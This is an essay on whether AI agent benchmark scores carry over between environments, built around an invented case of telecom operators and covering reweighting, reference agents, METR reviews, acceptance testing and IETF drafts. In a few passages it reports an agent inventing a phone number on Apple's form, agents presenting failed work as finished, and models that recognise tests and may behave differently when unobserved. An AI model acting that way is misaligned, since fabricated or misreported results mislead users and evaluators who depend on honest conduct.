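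The labels "easy" and "hard" can cause the same trouble. Suppose each operator calls a fault easy if its own engineers usually fix it within an hour, and operator B's engineers are more experienced. Some faults that count as easy in network B would count as hard in network A. Agent Y's 95% on easy faults would therefore come from a harder set of faults than agent X's 90%, so reweighting would underestimate Y's lead.

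Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula fails when the treatment affects the variable used for weighting. For agents, this rules out sorting tasks by the number of steps an agent took, for example. Hua and Lian have this problem because they reweight by whether the agent had read the necessary evidence. They calculate that agents given all the files would have scored 78.4% if they had read that evidence as often as agents given an expert's selection, which scored 76.9%. They conclude that access to evidence explains the whole difference between the environments.

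That explanation is plausible for the average, but whether an agent finds the evidence depends partly on the agent and on how hard the task is. On one task, agents that had read the evidence met 92.9% of the criteria with all the files and 78.6% with an expert's selection, so access to the evidence wasn't the only thing that affected their scores. The telecom operators would do better to sort faults by properties fixed before the run, such as the type of equipment or the number of devices affected.

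*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining whether a result can carry over and, if so, which formula to use. The procedure requires assumptions about what the two populations share and how they differ. For the telecom operators, engineers who know both networks would have to supply and defend these assumptions.

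### Correcting with a reference agent

If the operators have only total scores, they can both run the same unchanged agent, called a reference agent, to give the two networks a common point of comparison. Suppose it solves 85% of easy faults and 35% of hard ones. It then scores 75% in network A and 50% in network B.

Agent X is 7 points better than the reference agent, and agent Y is 20.5 points better. Subtracting X's lead from Y's puts Y ahead by 13.5 points. This correctly reverses the published order, but Y's true lead is only 6 points in network A and 8.5 in network B.

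The estimate is too large because the correction assumes that every agent loses as much as the reference agent when it moves to network B. The reference agent is unusually bad at hard faults and loses 25 points, while X loses 20 and Y loses 17.5. If d is the reference agent's loss, the estimate of Y's lead is

70.5 + d − 82 = d − 11.5

With a different reference agent, the correction could even rank the worse agent first. Suppose the reference agent solves 80% of easy faults and 70% of hard ones. It would score 78% in network A and 73% in network B, a loss of only 5 points, and the correction would put X, the worse agent, ahead by 6.5 points. In this example, the same error would occur with any reference agent whose success rates on easy and hard faults differ by less than 23 points.

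The *WorkWorlds* results show the same thing with real agents. In the misleading comparison, where Grok had all the files and Sol had an expert's selection, using Opus as the reference agent puts Grok ahead by about 5 points. That is close to Grok's true lead of 5.6 points with all the files but far below its lead of 11.4 with the selection. When Opus has all the files and Sol has the selection, the uncorrected gap between them is 12.8 points, while the true gap is between 19 and 20 in either environment. Using Grok as the reference agent gives a gap of 25.6 points, which is about as far from the true gap as the uncorrected one.

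School testing organisations have long faced this problem. When two groups of students take different versions of an exam, they use a method called equating to put the marks on one scale. In one design listed in *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026), two different groups answer some of the same questions, known as an anchor. If we treat agents as students and networks as exams, the anchor is a shared set of tasks, and a reference agent is a student who sits both exams. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that linking tests through shared test takers suits language models especially well, because a model can answer every question, which a person rarely can.

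Equating still requires assumptions. *The Missing Data Assumptions of the Neat Design* (Sinharay and Holland, 2025) points out that the anchor design leaves some scores missing because each group takes only one exam. *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design* (2022) describes this as an identifiability problem and notes that different methods address it with different assumptions. A good conversion between two exams should also work for every group of test takers, and the reference agent above violated this condition.

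A single anchor can mislead when the groups are very different or when the anchor measures the exam's subject poorly. Moses, Deng and Zhang (2010) try to address this by using two anchors in *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test (NEAT)*. The operators can likewise run more than one reference agent and choose ones with strengths similar to those of X and Y. In the example, the two reference agents give estimates 20 points apart, a sign that the networks don't affect all agents equally. If the estimates agreed, the assumption would be more believable but could still be wrong for X or Y.

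If the operators can sort faults into easy and hard ones, they can check whether a reference agent's success rate on each kind is the same in both networks. This is more useful than using the agent to correct the totals. A clear difference between the networks in either rate would show that the labels or the networks themselves aren't alike enough for simple reweighting.

A more flexible method is to estimate one ability for each model from many benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a separate curve for each benchmark that converts ability into an expected score, so a benchmark can shift some models' scores more than others. The curves all rise with ability, so a model with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Without an optional correction for models that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, the method can't represent two agents that are each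 better in a different network.

### When no comparison is possible

Some results can't be compared, such as those of the two operators if they publish only total scores and have no agents or tasks in common. Even detailed results may not be enough if one agent never faced a kind of task that matters. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, a Llama model had no runs on one of the four groups of tasks, so Huang labels a comparison over all four groups "unsupported". The model can still be compared with other agents on the other three groups, but that comparison is narrower.

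Different graders can also make results incomparable. In the same collection, success rates from an automatic checker were on average 8.6 points below the experts', while those from GPT-4o-mini as a judge were 7.9 points above. Two operators could therefore report success rates 16.5 points apart for the same runs. If they kept the logs, they can fix this by regrading the runs with one grader.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, propose deciding, before looking at the scores, whether to allow a comparison. They estimate how far the gap between the scores could have shifted because of differences in anything other than what is being compared. If this amount exceeds a limit set in advance, they refuse the comparison. Otherwise, they declare a winner only if the gap is larger than this amount and the sampling error combined.

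In their worked example, two programs write reports from papers that other software has found. Each program's score is the share of the required papers it receives, multiplied by 0.8 for the better program and 0.5 for the worse one. If the better program receives 20% of the required papers and the worse one receives 40%, they score 0.16 and 0.20, so the worse program ranks higher. If each received 50%, they would score 0.40 and 0.25. As with unequal memory limits, running more tests with the same unequal shares wouldn't correct the order.

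Han and colleagues applied the method to seven published systems that write biomedical literature reviews. A careful conventional analysis found a winner in 14 of the 21 pairs of systems, but their method gave no verdict on 11 pairs, including seven of those 14. The top-ranked system, LiRA, was the only one that had received the reference list of the review it was meant to reproduce. When every system got the list, LiRA's average score was fourth among the five published systems in the results, although most of the gaps between them were too small to establish an order.

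The method rejected the other six pairs because one system used a different language model and the researchers wanted to compare only what surrounds the model. A buyer of complete products would have no reason to reject those pairs. The researchers also chose the limit on outside differences, but a somewhat looser limit would still have excluded the five rejected pairs that involved LiRA. For those pairs, the estimated effect of unequal inputs was 0.70 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the typical limit was 0.21.

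A weaker assumption may still narrow the possibilities. Suppose the third operator knows only the two totals but is confident that agent Y would do at least as well in network A as it did in network B, because network A's faults are easier. Y would then score between 70.5% and 100% in network A, so X could be ahead there by as much as 11.5 points or behind by as much as 18. To choose between the agents, the operator needs each agent's success rate by kind of fault, or results for both agents on some of the same faults.

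## Judging whether a result will hold in one's own deployment

Suppose the third telecom operator finds a public benchmark in which agents X and Y diagnosed the same recorded faults under the same conditions. Y scored 78% and X 72%. This is a fair comparison on those faults, but the operator still has to judge whether Y would also do better than X in its own network, and how well Y would do there.

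UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French evaluation institute INESIA to be clear about which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. If the operator has already decided to buy one of the two agents, it only needs to know which one performs better. If it might buy neither and leave the work to its engineers, it also needs to know the success rate it can expect in its own network.

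### Listing the differences

The operator can describe its planned use of the agent under seven headings and compare each with the benchmark:

| | In the operator's network | In the benchmark | Could the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Half the faults are in radio equipment | One in ten is | Yes, if X is better at radio faults |
| Tools | An in-house ticket system | Standard commands | Yes, if Y handles unfamiliar tools badly |
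| Permissions | The agent may only read data | It may restart equipment | Yes, if Y relies on restarts |
| Data | Hundreds of log files, some out of date | Only the relevant logs | Yes, if X is better at searching |
| Users | Engineers who write short, vague requests | Complete instructions | Yes, if Y guesses when it should ask |
| Human approval | An engineer approves each diagnosis | Nobody intervenes | Only if Y's mistakes are harder to spot |
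| Cost of error | Some wrong diagnoses cause long outages | All failures count the same | The better buy could change, even if the success rates don't |

The ranking would reverse only if a difference in conditions lowered Y's score by over 6 points more than X's. Shifts of that size do happen; for example, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 shrank by 6.5 points in Hua and Lian's experiment.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) gives similar reasons why a ranking of coding models may not hold in one's own deployment, such as a different scaffold or private code that the model has never seen. Microsoft recommends using scores to rule out weak models, and the evidence from real work mostly supports this. Its claim that a score gives no information about a use the benchmark didn't test is too strong and conflicts with that recommendation.

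### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge whether a repair is good enough, but in a real software project a maintainer decides whether to merge it (add it to the project's code). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by agents, covering 95 of its 500 tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

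METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so that an agent with 34% would get 50%. On average, approval rates were 35 points below the automated success rates before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

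METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, so the true value could be between about 55% and 81%. This could move the gap by 5 to 7 points in either direction, but the gap would still be large.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these problems, and newer models may also do better.

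How agents rank can also depend on the standard used to judge their work. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A company that has to maintain the code for years shouldn't treat the two agents as tied.

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), examined how much work an agent's code needed to become acceptable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none ready to merge. Four of these had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that they needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent. This rough estimate covers only four changes, but it shows that an agent can fail the maintainers'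 standard and still save time. A buyer should therefore measure repair time as well as the approval rate.

Benchmark developers can close part of the gap by testing for more of what reviewers want. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns maintainers' review comments into separate automated tests, and many repairs that pass the ordinary tests fail these. Such tests are harder to write for work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the models' coding abilities were still improving quickly.

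### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the conditions of a client buying work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects from the freelance market, in 23 fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they consider the agent's work at least as good.

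When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

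Better models explain only part of this increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that the three models tested in mid-2026 also had stronger scaffolds than earlier models had.

Two models with similar scores on a coding benchmark can perform very differently on the Remote Labor Index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, both in Claude Code. On the index, Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Someone who had seen only the coding scores would have predicted the right order but expected the models to be nearly equal.

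An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean a company could hand over 41.3% of its own work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much of the work in a real company is finding out what a client or colleague wants. The index also averages only about ten projects per field, too few for an architecture firm to choose an agent from the architecture results alone.

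### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents a few long, real-world tasks and studying their logs closely. People may help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, as long as they record what they did.

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, had to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

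The logs show that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, so approval was a fairly lenient test of the agent's work.

This kind of test is good for discovering obstacles that a benchmark leaves out, such as forms, accounts and long waits. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it is a poor way to choose between agents, because chance can affect the results more than the difference between two agents when each runs only once or twice. A single success also isn't much evidence that an agent is reliable.

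### Do rankings carry over to people's work?

One way to check whether a result will hold in one's own deployment is to randomly assign people different models and compare how they do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so it worked 1.8 times as fast.

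Fable 5 also leads Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index, by 16.1% to 4.17%. The two models ranked in the same order in people's work, but the ratio between them was almost four on the index and 1.8 in working speed. This is only one pair of models on one task, and two models with similar scores on the index could easily rank in the opposite order in people's work.

A faster agent may also create more work for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output rose less than that gain would suggest. With agents, the cause was code review, which took longer and more often led to revisions. A company whose reviewers are already busy may gain little from an agent that writes more code.

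### When nobody checks the work

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Suppose agent Y diagnoses 1,000 faults a month with 90% accuracy, so 100 diagnoses are wrong. If an engineer checks every diagnosis and catches 95% of the mistakes, five a month get through. Y would need 99.5% accuracy to do as well without supervision.

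But checking takes 83 hours a month at five minutes per diagnosis. The engineer may also catch fewer than 95% of the mistakes if the agent usually presents failed work as finished, as agents did in Li and colleagues' tests.

Mistakes can also accumulate when nobody corrects them. If a repair has ten stages and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all ten without a mistake only 35% of the time.

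### Agents that recognise a test

Kapoor and colleagues, citing research by Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo, note that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. They argue that this is mainly a problem for tests of conduct. An agent that repairs a fault during a test is able to repair it, whether or not it knew about the test. But an agent that asks permission before restarting equipment in a test may not ask when it sees no sign of being tested, so a forecast could underestimate how often it will break the rules.

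The forecast can also be wrong in the other direction. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking for one.

If agent X recognises tests more often than agent Y, a test could wrongly rank how well they follow rules. The operator can make its test less recognisable by using real tickets in their original wording. A capable model may still recognise the test, so the operator should also compare the violation rate in the test with the rate during a period of supervised use.

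### A local acceptance test

Running the agents on one's own tasks removes many of the differences in the table above. Microsoft recommends starting with five to ten common tasks that some models can complete and others can't. The tester gives each model the same prompts and tools, then compares the quality of the work, the cost, the consistency and how well the model follows the company's instructions.

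Such a small test is enough to discover that an agent can't use the ticket system, but a decision to let the agent work on a live network needs a larger one. The operator could proceed like this:

1. Draw faults at random from last year's tickets, and add extra examples of rare but serious kinds. Remove the recorded solutions from everything the agent can read.
2. Copy the real tools, permissions, data and filters into an isolated environment. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends giving the tester the same kind of access as an ordinary user, while making sure that the test can't affect live systems.
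3. Set the pass mark before the first run. Singapore AISI suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however good the agent is overall, such as disconnecting emergency calls. For other failures, the operator can compare the agent with its own engineers or with the system it uses now.
4. Mix the agents' diagnoses with some by human engineers, and have other engineers grade them all without knowing who wrote which. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from an agent.
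5. Use some of the faults to choose between the agents and adjust the settings, and keep the rest for a final test of the chosen agent.

The fifth step matters because Singapore AISI advises fixing any unacceptable failure and retesting until it is gone. Passing the same case after a fix shows that the fix worked on that case, but it is little evidence of how often the agent will fail on new ones.

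Suppose the final test has 60 faults and the agent makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5% that is 4.6%, so a failure rate of about 5% is still just possible at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the highest failure rate that n perfect runs leave open is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
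|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

One failure in 60 runs raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. The calculation also assumes that each run covers a different fault and that these faults resemble future ones.

At a failure rate of 5%, an operator with 1,000 faults a month would get 50 wrong diagnoses a month. This may be acceptable if an engineer checks every diagnosis. For critical infrastructure, Princeton researchers have argued for a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Showing this with tests alone would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. An operator that can't do that many runs has to limit the damage a failure can cause, for instance by letting the agent propose repairs but not carry them out.

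### Monitoring after deployment

Real use soon provides far more cases than a test. If an agent's failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, an operator with 1,000 faults a month will see about 70 failures instead of 50. The monthly count usually varies by only about 7 by chance, so the rise would be noticeable. In a test with 60 runs, the expected number of failures would rise from 3 to 4.2, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

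Monitoring can also find mistakes that appear only after someone has approved the work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 changes by coding agents that open-source projects had accepted, along with 5,044 human changes from the same projects and period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Some of this difference could be because people may give agents different kinds of work.

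Some failures stay hidden unless somebody measures the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that agents had made to speed up software. Nine either brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. The telecom operator should likewise check whether a fault went away after the repair, not just whether an engineer closed the ticket.

Conditions keep changing while the operator monitors the agent. The vendor updates the model, the network gets new equipment, and engineers who have come to trust the agent start giving it harder faults. The agent's success rate may then fall even though it is as good as before.

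METR had this kind of problem when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers. An experiment with data from early 2025 found that experienced developers took 20% longer when they used AI. A second experiment began in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their tasks without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

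The operator can separate some of these causes by running the agent on a fixed set of old faults every month, and whenever the model or scaffold changes. If the success rate in live use and the score on the old faults both fall, the agent or its hosting service has probably changed. If only the success rate in live use falls, the faults or the users have probably changed. The old faults will gradually become less typical of the network, so the operator has to add new ones and report their results separately.

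None of this shows whether agent X would now be the better choice, because only agent Y is in use. To find out, the operator can send a random share of new faults to X, with the same supervision as Y. Both agents then face the same changes in the network, and the operator can compare them month by month.

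## What the IETF drafts on network agents ask for and omit

The two telecom operators in the invented case each tested an agent in their own way. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations* (Contreras, 2026) proposes a method that operators could share. It covers agents that configure networks, find the causes of faults and optimise performance. Luis Contreras, of the Spanish telecom company Telefónica, wants the method to be reproducible and independent of any vendor.

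Contreras's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. Contreras submitted his to the IETF's benchmarking working group on 6 July 2026. In August, the IETF's *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)* page listed it among related drafts by individuals, not among those the group had adopted. The materials from the July meeting in Vienna include slides about it (IETF, 2026). By late August, Contreras had not posted a second version, and the first doesn't seem to have prompted any discussion on the group's mailing list.

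The draft's intended status is "informational", like that of all 47 documents the group has published since 1991. Even if the group adopts the draft and the IETF publishes it, it would be guidance, not a standard.

### What testers would have to do

Testers would have to document the system under test, meaning everything whose performance the score describes. This includes the model and its version, settings such as temperature, prompts, memory, tools and their permissions, and any safety guardrails or human approvals.

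Testers must also report anything the agent remembers from one run to the next. If an agent saves notes after a failed run, it may do better on its next attempt at the same task, so ten runs of that task aren't ten independent results. Contreras asks testers only to disclose this memory, but a tester who wants to know how the agent handles a new fault would have to clear it before each run.

Each task needs a clear objective, expected outputs and success criteria that the tester sets in advance. The tests run in an emulated network, a digital twin (a software copy of a real network) or a controlled physical network. Testers must repeat them because agents behave partly at random. The final report covers the system, tasks, environment, results and time of the test. It also includes the execution logs, which let other people look for shortcuts and grading errors.

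Contreras proposes 14 metrics in five groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Performance | Time to complete a task, time to the first action, number of steps |
| Effectiveness | Success rate, pass/fail ratio, partial completion rate |
| Efficiency | Tokens, tool calls, computing resources |
| Robustness | Success with perturbed inputs, success after retries, stability across runs |
| Coverage | Share of task types handled, generalisation across scenarios |

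### Metrics that add nothing or mislead

The pass/fail ratio is the number of successful runs divided by the number of failed ones. If s is the success rate, the ratio is s/(1 − s), so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. The ratio can make the difference between two agents look larger. Agent X's success rate of 82% becomes a ratio of 4.6 and agent Y's 70.5% becomes 2.4, so X's vendor could advertise a result "nearly twice as good". The ratio is undefined for an agent that never fails.

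A more serious problem with the first coverage metric is that a tester can raise the score just by running the agent more. The metric counts a task type as handled if the agent succeeds at least once during the whole test. An agent with a 30% chance of success in each run has a 30% chance of getting credit for that task type after one run, and a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) after ten. Contreras tells testers to repeat their runs but doesn't say how many times.

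The effect is stronger if a task type contains many tasks. With 20 tasks and five runs of each, an agent that succeeds in 3% of its runs still has a 95% chance of at least one success. An operator would learn more from the share of task types in which the agent's success rate reaches a useful level, such as 90%.

The partial completion rate is hard to interpret because it counts only runs that meet some but not all of the objectives. An agent that completes every task scores 0%, and so does one that never meets any objective. Meeting one objective out of ten counts the same as meeting nine.

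The retry metric can favour the worse agent. Suppose one agent fails 10 of 100 tasks at first and solves 2 of those by retrying, while another fails 40 and then solves 20 of those. Their retry success rates are 20% and 50%, but the first agent solves 92 tasks in total and the second solves 80. The first agent's few failures may have been on harder tasks. Contreras also doesn't say whether a retry starts from a restored network or from the one the agent has just misconfigured.

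Two of the performance metrics depend on how agents work internally. An agent can shorten its time to first action by immediately requesting data it doesn't need. The number of steps may include internal decisions, which a tester can't count if the vendor hides the agent's reasoning.

### Whether the network belongs to the system under test

Contreras lists three parts of the system under test: the agent, its tool interfaces and a reference network, which can include controllers and other equipment. But he then draws the system's boundary at the agent's inputs and outputs, and assigns external systems such as controllers to the test environment.

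These two descriptions conflict. If the network is part of the system under test, a score describes the agent and the network together, and moving the agent to another network creates a new system. Treating the network as part of the environment suits a comparison of agents, because the network then belongs to the conditions e and a tester can hold it fixed while changing the agent.

The choice also affects measured resource use, which Contreras defines as the resources consumed by the system under test. These include the processors and memory of the network's controller only on the first reading.

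Completion time depends on the network. An agent that makes five changes waits 200 seconds if the controller takes 40 seconds to apply each one, but only 25 seconds if the controller takes five. Testers could use the logs to report waiting time separately, but the draft doesn't ask for this.

### What the draft leaves open

Contreras's own notes mark several decisions as unfinished:

- how many retries an agent gets
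- how many perturbations to use in the robustness tests, and of what kind
- the minimum number of runs
- how to measure resource use, and over what period
- what the reference network should contain, and whether the document should define it at all
- the structure of the report, for which he suggests a machine-readable format such as YANG, a language for describing network data

The security section consists of the words "To be completed."

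The drafts also have gaps that they don't note. Testers must describe the prompts, memory and tools, but not the scaffold's code or version. Two agents with identical descriptions could therefore differ in how they shorten a long history or when they retry a failed call.

Contreras's draft counts a timeout as a failure but has no instruction for testers to state the time limit, and it doesn't mention limits on memory or tokens. Gupta and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that removing such limits can turn a near tie into a clear lead, so two testers could both follow the draft and reach different conclusions.

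The draft does not require testers to check the grader. They must apply the success criteria consistently, but a grader that consistently rejects a valid configuration would meet this requirement. Testers could catch some grader faults by grading a known solution and an agent that does nothing.

The drafts also give no rule for deciding whether a difference between agents is real. Contreras suggests a standard deviation or confidence interval to show how stable one agent's results are, but doesn't say how large a gap between two agents has to be before an operator should rank one above the other.

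The draft's scope includes "safety-related behavior", but none of the 14 metrics measures safety separately. Policy violations and timeouts both count as failed runs, so the success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up from one that disconnects a city's mobile phones. An agent that restarts the wrong router before repairing the fault may count as successful if the criteria cover only the final state of the network. Testers would need to report forbidden or harmful actions separately, with some measure of their severity. The working group's list includes another individual draft, on security tests for AI agents, but Contreras doesn't refer to it.

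Most of these gaps are normal in an eight-page first version, and an author could fill them without changing the method. Deciding which network the agents should work on is harder.

### A common network or a representative one

The IETF working group's charter limits it to laboratory tests and excludes benchmarks for live networks. The tests should be vendor independent or apply to a whole type of technology. The group doesn't set acceptance criteria, because the demands on a technology vary by deployment.

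This approach works well for a device such as a router, because any laboratory can send it the same artificial traffic. An agent needs a whole network to work on, and its score depends on which network the tester chooses.

Contreras wants the test network to resemble the one where the agent will work, including its topology, vendors, software versions, protocols and services. This makes the result more useful to the network's operator but harder for anyone else to compare with results from other networks.

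Suppose operators A and B both follow the draft in full. Operator A builds a copy of its own network and tests agent X there. Operator B does the same with agent Y. They publish the same scores as before, 82% and 70.5%, but add their logs and a list of prompts and tools. The third operator can see that the networks differ, and the logs may help it sort the faults by kind. But it still has only two of the four scores it needs for a full comparison.

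The draft does include one metric that could help, generalisation across scenarios, which is whether an agent still performs acceptably on equivalent tasks when the topology, vendors or protocols change. However, Contreras gives no formula for it and doesn't define "acceptable". He also allows network operators to leave it out, because they already know which network they will use.

In the draft's defence, an operator only needs to choose an agent for itself. If operator A tests both X and Y in a copy of its own network, the comparison is fair and applies to the network A cares about, whether or not B can use the result. Results from a common network might even mislead A, because agents can rank differently under different conditions.

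This defence is convincing for a large operator that can build a realistic test network and get access to every agent it is considering. It doesn't help a smaller operator that has to rely on published results, or a vendor that wants to publish one score for all its customers. The draft gives them better documentation but doesn't make the scores comparable.

Even a large operator has reason to keep the generalisation metric, because its network will change. If agent X leads by 5 points today but fails on the software the operator plans to install next year, agent Y may be the better purchase. The operator could test both agents on the current and planned software versions and report each success rate.

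A later version of the draft could ask for results on both the operator's own network and a small set of tasks that all operators share. The shared tasks would allow comparisons between operators, while the local results would show whether the ranking holds in a particular network. Operators would need a way to exchange tasks to do this.

### A shared format for tasks

*A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common task format. This Internet-Draft, also from July 2026, is addressed to a network management group in the IETF's sister organisation for research. *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a set of slides about the proposal, explains that existing benchmarks for network agents use incompatible task formats, tests and metrics.

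The draft describes 40 configuration tasks in routing, traffic priorities and security, so it covers less than Contreras's draft, which also includes troubleshooting and optimisation. Each task is a structured text file with five parts:

1. the intent, which is a plain-language description of what the network should do
2. the topology, meaning the devices and their connections
3. the starting configuration of each device
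4. one or more correct solutions
5. the tests that decide whether the network now works as intended

The GNS3 emulator runs the router makers' own software on this topology. The agent receives the intent and can look up the topology, read or change a device's configuration, or run a read-only command. The grader then runs the tests, and the main score is the share passed. A configuration counts as correct if it passes all of them, even if it looks nothing like the stored solutions. An operator can run the same tests on an ordinary automation script to find out whether an agent is needed.

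Two further scores help to explain failures. The command score is an F1 score, as in the repaired ComtradeBench, that compares the agent's commands with a stored solution. The reasoning score compares the agent's reasoning with a written explanation. It converts both texts into lists of numbers, r₁ and r₂, that represent their meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity:

(r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

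This is a weak measure of correct reasoning, because "Allow traffic from the branch office" and "block traffic from the branch office" would probably get similar numbers despite having opposite effects. For agents that work in several steps, a language model first summarises the reasoning, so the score also depends on that model. Cui and colleagues sensibly use neither score to decide whether a run succeeded.

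The draft's own example shows a problem with the main score too. The task is to create a route from a router named NewYork to one named Washington over a particular link. One stored solution gives the address of the next router, 192.0.2.2. Another, labelled as coming from a successful agent run, names the outgoing port instead. Both should send traffic the right way. But the example's test checks for the address 192.0.2.2, and a Cisco router normally lists the second kind of route as "directly connected", without that address, so the test would reject a valid solution.

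The example is only an illustration, and its developers could easily correct it, but it has the same kind of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. Cui and colleagues plan to collect new solutions from runs that pass every test. This will make the command and reasoning scores fairer to unusual approaches, but it won't fix tests that are too narrow, because solutions from runs that fail them aren't collected.

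### What a shared format doesn't settle

Two operators who run different agents on the same task files remove one large difference between their tests, but other conditions can still vary. A run ends when the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on commands, but Cui and colleagues don't say what that limit should be or how many times to run each task. Tasks imported from other benchmarks must include the intent, the topology and the tests, but not a starting configuration. Without one, two testers could give their agents different amounts of work.

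Testers can also connect the agent to the network through direct calls or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. They may add tools that handle larger operations, such as configuring many devices at once. Du found that, on four tasks, a more structured interface reduced the average time by 47% and the number of tokens by 81% compared with direct calls. Four tasks are few, and Du's slides give no success rates, but the difference is large enough that testers should use the same interface for every agent.

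An interface can also do part of the agent's work. Cui and colleagues mention that MCP software could translate general instructions into each vendor's commands. This may suit a product, but a benchmark score obtained with it would not show whether the agent knows the commands. ComtradeBench's original scaffold caused the same problem.

The format could still reduce the conflict between testing on a common network and testing on a representative one. Operator A could turn real jobs from its network into task files, and operator B could run its own agent on them. The two operators would then share a set of tasks that represents A's network.

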